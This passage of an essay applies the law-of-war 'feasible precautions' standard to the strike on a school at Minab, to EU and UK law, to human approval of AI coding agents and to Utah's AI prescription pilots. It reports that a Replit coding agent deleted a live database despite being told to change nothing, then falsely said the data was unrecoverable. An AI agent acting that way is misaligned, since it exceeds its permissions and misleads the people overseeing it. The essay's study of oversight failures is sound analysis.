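The mission acknowledged that its evidence did not include American responses to its requests or a full account of the internal investigation. Its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the proof a criminal court requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.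 As the Associated Press reported them, neither response explained how the school became a target.

### The unfinished inquiry

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. CNN reported that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that this stage almost always follows a strike this important, but that nobody had ordered it by early July.

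A US official told CNN that the Pentagon had appointed an investigator from outside Central Command, and that this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because agencies involved in the strike should not examine their own part in it. This is a legitimate concern about the DIA, whose entry was wrong. But one of CNN's sources said that the two reviews could have happened at the same time, and that the DIA's work could have served as evidence for the investigator.

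The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official said further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Jerusalem Post, also citing an anonymous source, reported that another reason may have been that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

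On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded an unclassified version of the findings within a week. In a letter quoted by Stewart and Ali, the senators wrote that the military was obliged to take "all feasible precautions" to prevent civilian harm. They asked for a plan to prevent similar mistakes, and noted that the Iranian toll would make this the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since the bombing of a shelter in Iraq in 1991. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for publication, according to UN Geneva's *Iran*. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October.

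Secrecy may also have affected later strikes. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigator had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid mistakes. Once Central Command knew that an old entry had led to the deaths at Minab, it had a much stronger reason to check every similar entry before the next attack. Telling the planners what to look for would have been a feasible precaution, even if the government had good reasons to keep the full findings secret.

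## Applying the standard to AI outside armed conflict

Article 57 applies only in armed conflict, but many people elsewhere have to approve or reject what AI recommends. A doctor signs a prescription that software has drafted. A loan officer sees a credit score next to an application. A programmer decides whether an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may run a command. Like the officer in a targeting cell, each has to decide how much to check before approving.

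Asking which checks are feasible, given the stakes and the time, is useful in all three jobs, though the answers differ. A bank can usually take another day over a loan, so it can rarely claim it lacked time. A hospital may have weeks to review a repeat prescription but only minutes to treat a patient with sepsis. A company running AI agents resembles the overloaded targeting cell, because its programmers may see hundreds of requests a day, only a few of which could do serious damage. But these organisations already have legal duties, some of which are more specific or stricter than Article 57.

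### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the nearest thing to a general rule on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness and much of the AI in medical devices, but not most coding agents. The Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

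In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties. The start date for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places a duty on the developer, who may have none under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It also sets one firm minimum. If software identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera feed, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the user acts on it, except in some police and border work.

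For other systems, the article leaves open how much checking is enough. A bank could buy well-designed software, train its staff and still allow them 20 seconds for each application. A lawyer could argue that such oversight is not "effective". The feasibility standard would make that argument easier, because the bank would have to explain why it could not allow five minutes.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

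Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

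A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision.

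The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how the score worked. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

This reasoning suits recommendation software better than any rule based only on whether a human made the final decision. Whoever generated the scores for a list like the one Lavender reportedly produced would count as a decision-maker if officers nearly always followed them. However, the reasoning does not establish how carefully the human must review the recommendation. Even a reviewer who often departs from the score may do so for bad reasons.

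### Negligence and the British safety duty

In negligence, an injured person can claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom calculate this literally, but the idea is close to Wolf's reading of "feasible".

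Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply negligence law to AI agents. They argue that agents have already taken enough unauthorised, irreversible actions to make this kind of harm foreseeable. A company therefore could not escape liability just because nobody could have predicted what its particular agent would do. It also cannot easily blame the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

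British safety law demands more. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and other people their work affects "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a collapse in an underground roadway, the Court of Appeal interpreted the same phrase in earlier legislation. It held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, an employer on trial must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

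| Rule | When a further check is due | What the rule adds to "everything feasible" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | When oversight would otherwise be ineffective or too weak for the risk | Duties on developers, and two people to confirm a biometric match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | When the person affected asks for human intervention | Rights to be heard and to contest the decision |
| Negligence | When a reasonable person would have made it | Compensation for the person harmed |
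| British safety duty | Unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | A burden of proof on the employer |

The burden of proof in the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the addition to the feasible precautions standard most worth borrowing. The International Law Association's study group already presumes that precautions are required in war, but an attacker can keep the evidence secret. A hospital prosecuted under the Act would have to produce evidence that a further check was not reasonably practicable, or risk conviction.

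### Where the comparison with war fails

The law of war accepts that a proportionate attack may kill civilians who gain nothing from it. Civil law has no equivalent. Doctors expose patients to risk, but for the patient's own benefit and normally with consent. The definition of feasible should not be adapted by replacing "military considerations" with "business considerations", because a company could then claim that a launch date justified leaving out a safety check.

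A more awkward difference is that the study group rejects financial cost as a reason for an attacker to omit a precaution, whereas negligence law and the British safety duty both take it into account. Civil law is more lenient here, but a company that saves money on a check may have to pay for the harm that follows, which gives it a reason to weigh the cost against the risk honestly.

Holding fire is usually the safe choice for civilians near a doubtful target, so a presumption against attacking makes sense. Medicine and lending often have no safe default. A doctor who refuses every doubtful prescription will leave some sick people untreated, and a bank that refuses every doubtful loan will turn away some people who would have repaid. Reviewers in both fields have to count wrong refusals as harm to the people the review is meant to protect.

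Civilian organisations can also use precautions that an attacker cannot. A loan officer who doubts a record can telephone the applicant to check it. A bank can reverse a refusal a week later, and a hospital can start treatment at a low dose. Where a mistake is easy to undo, a review after the decision may protect people almost as well as one before it.

Appeals are a poor substitute for checking when a system makes the same mistake thousands of times. Blycha and colleagues point to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income figures to calculate welfare debts. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people. They could contest the debts, but many paid out of fear or did not know how the government had calculated the amount. The government could have checked the income records before sending the demands.

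### An AI agent that asks to delete production data

Suppose an agent that is tidying a company's systems asks a programmer for permission to delete a table from the production database, which customers depend on. In five minutes, the programmer could find out when the last backup ran, whether the last restore test succeeded, and whether the agent could delete the backup too. At $100 an hour, the check costs about $8.

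The other figures are also invented. If one such request in 500 would delete something the company needs, and one backup in ten does not work, the chance that a request causes permanent loss is one in 5,000. The table shows when each test would require the check, assuming the check always reveals a faulty backup. The British test would apply only if the loss could endanger health or safety, as with hospital records.

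| Cost of losing the data | Expected loss per request | Strict practicability | Hand's formula | Gross disproportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $200 | Check | Check | Check |
| $100,000 | $20 | Check | Check | Check |
| $25,000 | $5 | Check | No check | Check |
| $1,000 | $0.20 | Check | No check | No check |

Under each of the tests, the programmer should make the check when the data is important. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data. A programmer should therefore check the backup system directly instead of asking the agent whether a backup exists.

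*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

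Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

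For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

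*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well people review an AI's requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

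An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Humans stopped only six that it had let through, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the product and made auto mode the default a week after publishing the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The article also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which a company would need to know to compare auto mode fairly with human review. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that a company should not rely on routine approvals to protect its data unless its own tests give a much better figure.

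A company might tell its programmers to read every request, but reading 200 requests at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. If three of the 200 could destroy production data, checking those three properly would take 15 minutes, so the software has to separate them from the rest. A company that sends its staff hundreds of requests a day has helped to create the shortage of time, as with an overloaded targeting cell.

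The request should also contain what the programmer needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A useful request would state the database's name, whether it is live, how many records it holds, and the date of the last working backup. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

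People examine requests they can understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some rejections probably reflect a preference for another design rather than a danger, but the difference suggests that reviewing plans works better than reviewing individual commands.

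Better still, the company can make deletion reversible. It could have the database hide a deleted table for 30 days before erasing it, and deny the agent permission to shorten that period. The delay protects the data even if nobody reads the agent's request, and it costs little more than the storage. A military attacker has no comparable precaution, because no one can undo a strike. Under a feasibility standard, a company that could easily have added such a delay would have trouble defending a process that depended on a tired programmer noticing one bad command.

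Some deletions have to be immediate, for example when a customer's personal data has leaked. In these few cases, a named person should check the backup and the scope of the command before approving it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Utah's AI prescription pilot

In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI may prescribe only a short list of creams and gels, and must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and anyone under 18 to a human. Physicians review the AI's decisions in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

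ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

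The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in at least 95% of cases, there are no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight.

These conditions give the state real evidence, but less than one might infer from the numbers. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, though real patients may provide worse photographs or leave out part of their history.

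Physicians may also agree with the AI when it is wrong. Suppose it gets ten of the first 100 prescriptions wrong, and each of the two physicians notices only half of these errors. If they miss the same five, they would agree with the AI in 95 cases, and it would pass despite being wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they should notice seven or eight of the errors, and the AI would fail. But they may well miss the same ones if both see its plausible recommendation first. The state could reduce this problem by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, and by planting some wrong recommendations.

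The first step down, from approval beforehand to review afterwards, is harder to justify. Assume that a review takes three minutes and that stage 2 covers 400 patients. Two physicians approving every prescription would need 40 hours in total, and one physician reviewing each case afterwards would need 20. The step saves 20 hours over at least eight weeks, or at most two and a half hours a week.

Nolla could have one physician approve each prescription before it goes out and save the same 20 hours as by reviewing it afterwards. The only advantage of reviewing afterwards is that the patient doesn't have to wait. The company says its clinicians are available around the clock, so the wait could be short, and acne can nearly always wait a few hours. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and the physician noticed half the errors, approval beforehand would spare ten of the 400 patients up to a week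 on the wrong treatment. Prior review by one physician is feasible on the strict reading, and probably also on Wolf's.

The best argument for the step is that the state needs to learn how the system performs with less supervision, and acne creams are a fairly safe way to test this. Patients have consented, and most mistakes would cause irritation or a few wasted weeks. That is a sensible reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that the earlier check was no longer feasible.

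The second step, to a 10% sample, can save much more time. At 10,000 patients a month, reviewing every case would take 500 hours and reviewing a tenth would take 50. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians noticed half of the errors, they would find 50 mistakes in a full review and about five in the sample. Finding the other 45 would take 450 hours, or ten hours each. Utah has a shortage of health workers, and physicians could use those hours to see patients with more serious conditions. For low-risk creams, the feasibility standard could well allow this step.

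The standard would not allow a switch from full review to sampling merely because the 500th patient had enrolled. If Nolla had only 100 patients a month, full review would take five hours, and there would be little reason to stop. A monthly sample of ten files would also probably miss a problem, since at an error rate of 5% there is a 60% chance that the sample contains no errors. The state should therefore tie the switch to the number of patients and the measured error rate, and set a minimum number of files to sample as well as a percentage.

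Reviewing a sample can reveal that the software has become less accurate, but unlike a full review, it does nothing for the nine patients in ten whose files nobody opens. Those patients have to notice a problem themselves. Nolla has weekly check-ins and reviews every reported side effect, which should catch most bad reactions but is less likely to catch a skin condition that the AI has mistaken for acne and that causes no immediate discomfort.

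Utah's other pilots do adjust the review to the risk. For repeat prescriptions of psychiatric drugs, physicians must approve the first 250 with more than 98% agreement and review the next 1,000 afterwards with more than 99%, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A third company, Doctronic, was originally allowed to move on after 250 repeat prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

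In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every prescription. That was a good reason in the first stage, but it cannot justify the later stages, in which no physician reviews prescriptions before the medicine goes out.

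State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* has since reported some reassuring but undated results. Physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. Comparing these two rates of agreement is more informative than using a fixed 95%. If two physicians working separately would choose the same treatment only 90% of the time, 95% agreement with the AI might mean that they were deferring to it.

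Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. The feasibility standard would not set such a minimum. If a clinic had few physicians and no time, it might excuse a thin review of poor software, unless another rule prohibited the software. A licensing test could set that minimum in medicine, as the duty not to attack an unverified target does in war.

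Utah's patients also have protections that the law of war does not give to civilians. They can ask for a human physician at any time and sue for malpractice, and the companies must insure against the AI's mistakes or cover the cost themselves. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires companies like Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record for every prescription, including those that no physician has read. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but it makes the prescription safer only if that physician can also slow the system down, ask for a larger sample or stop it.
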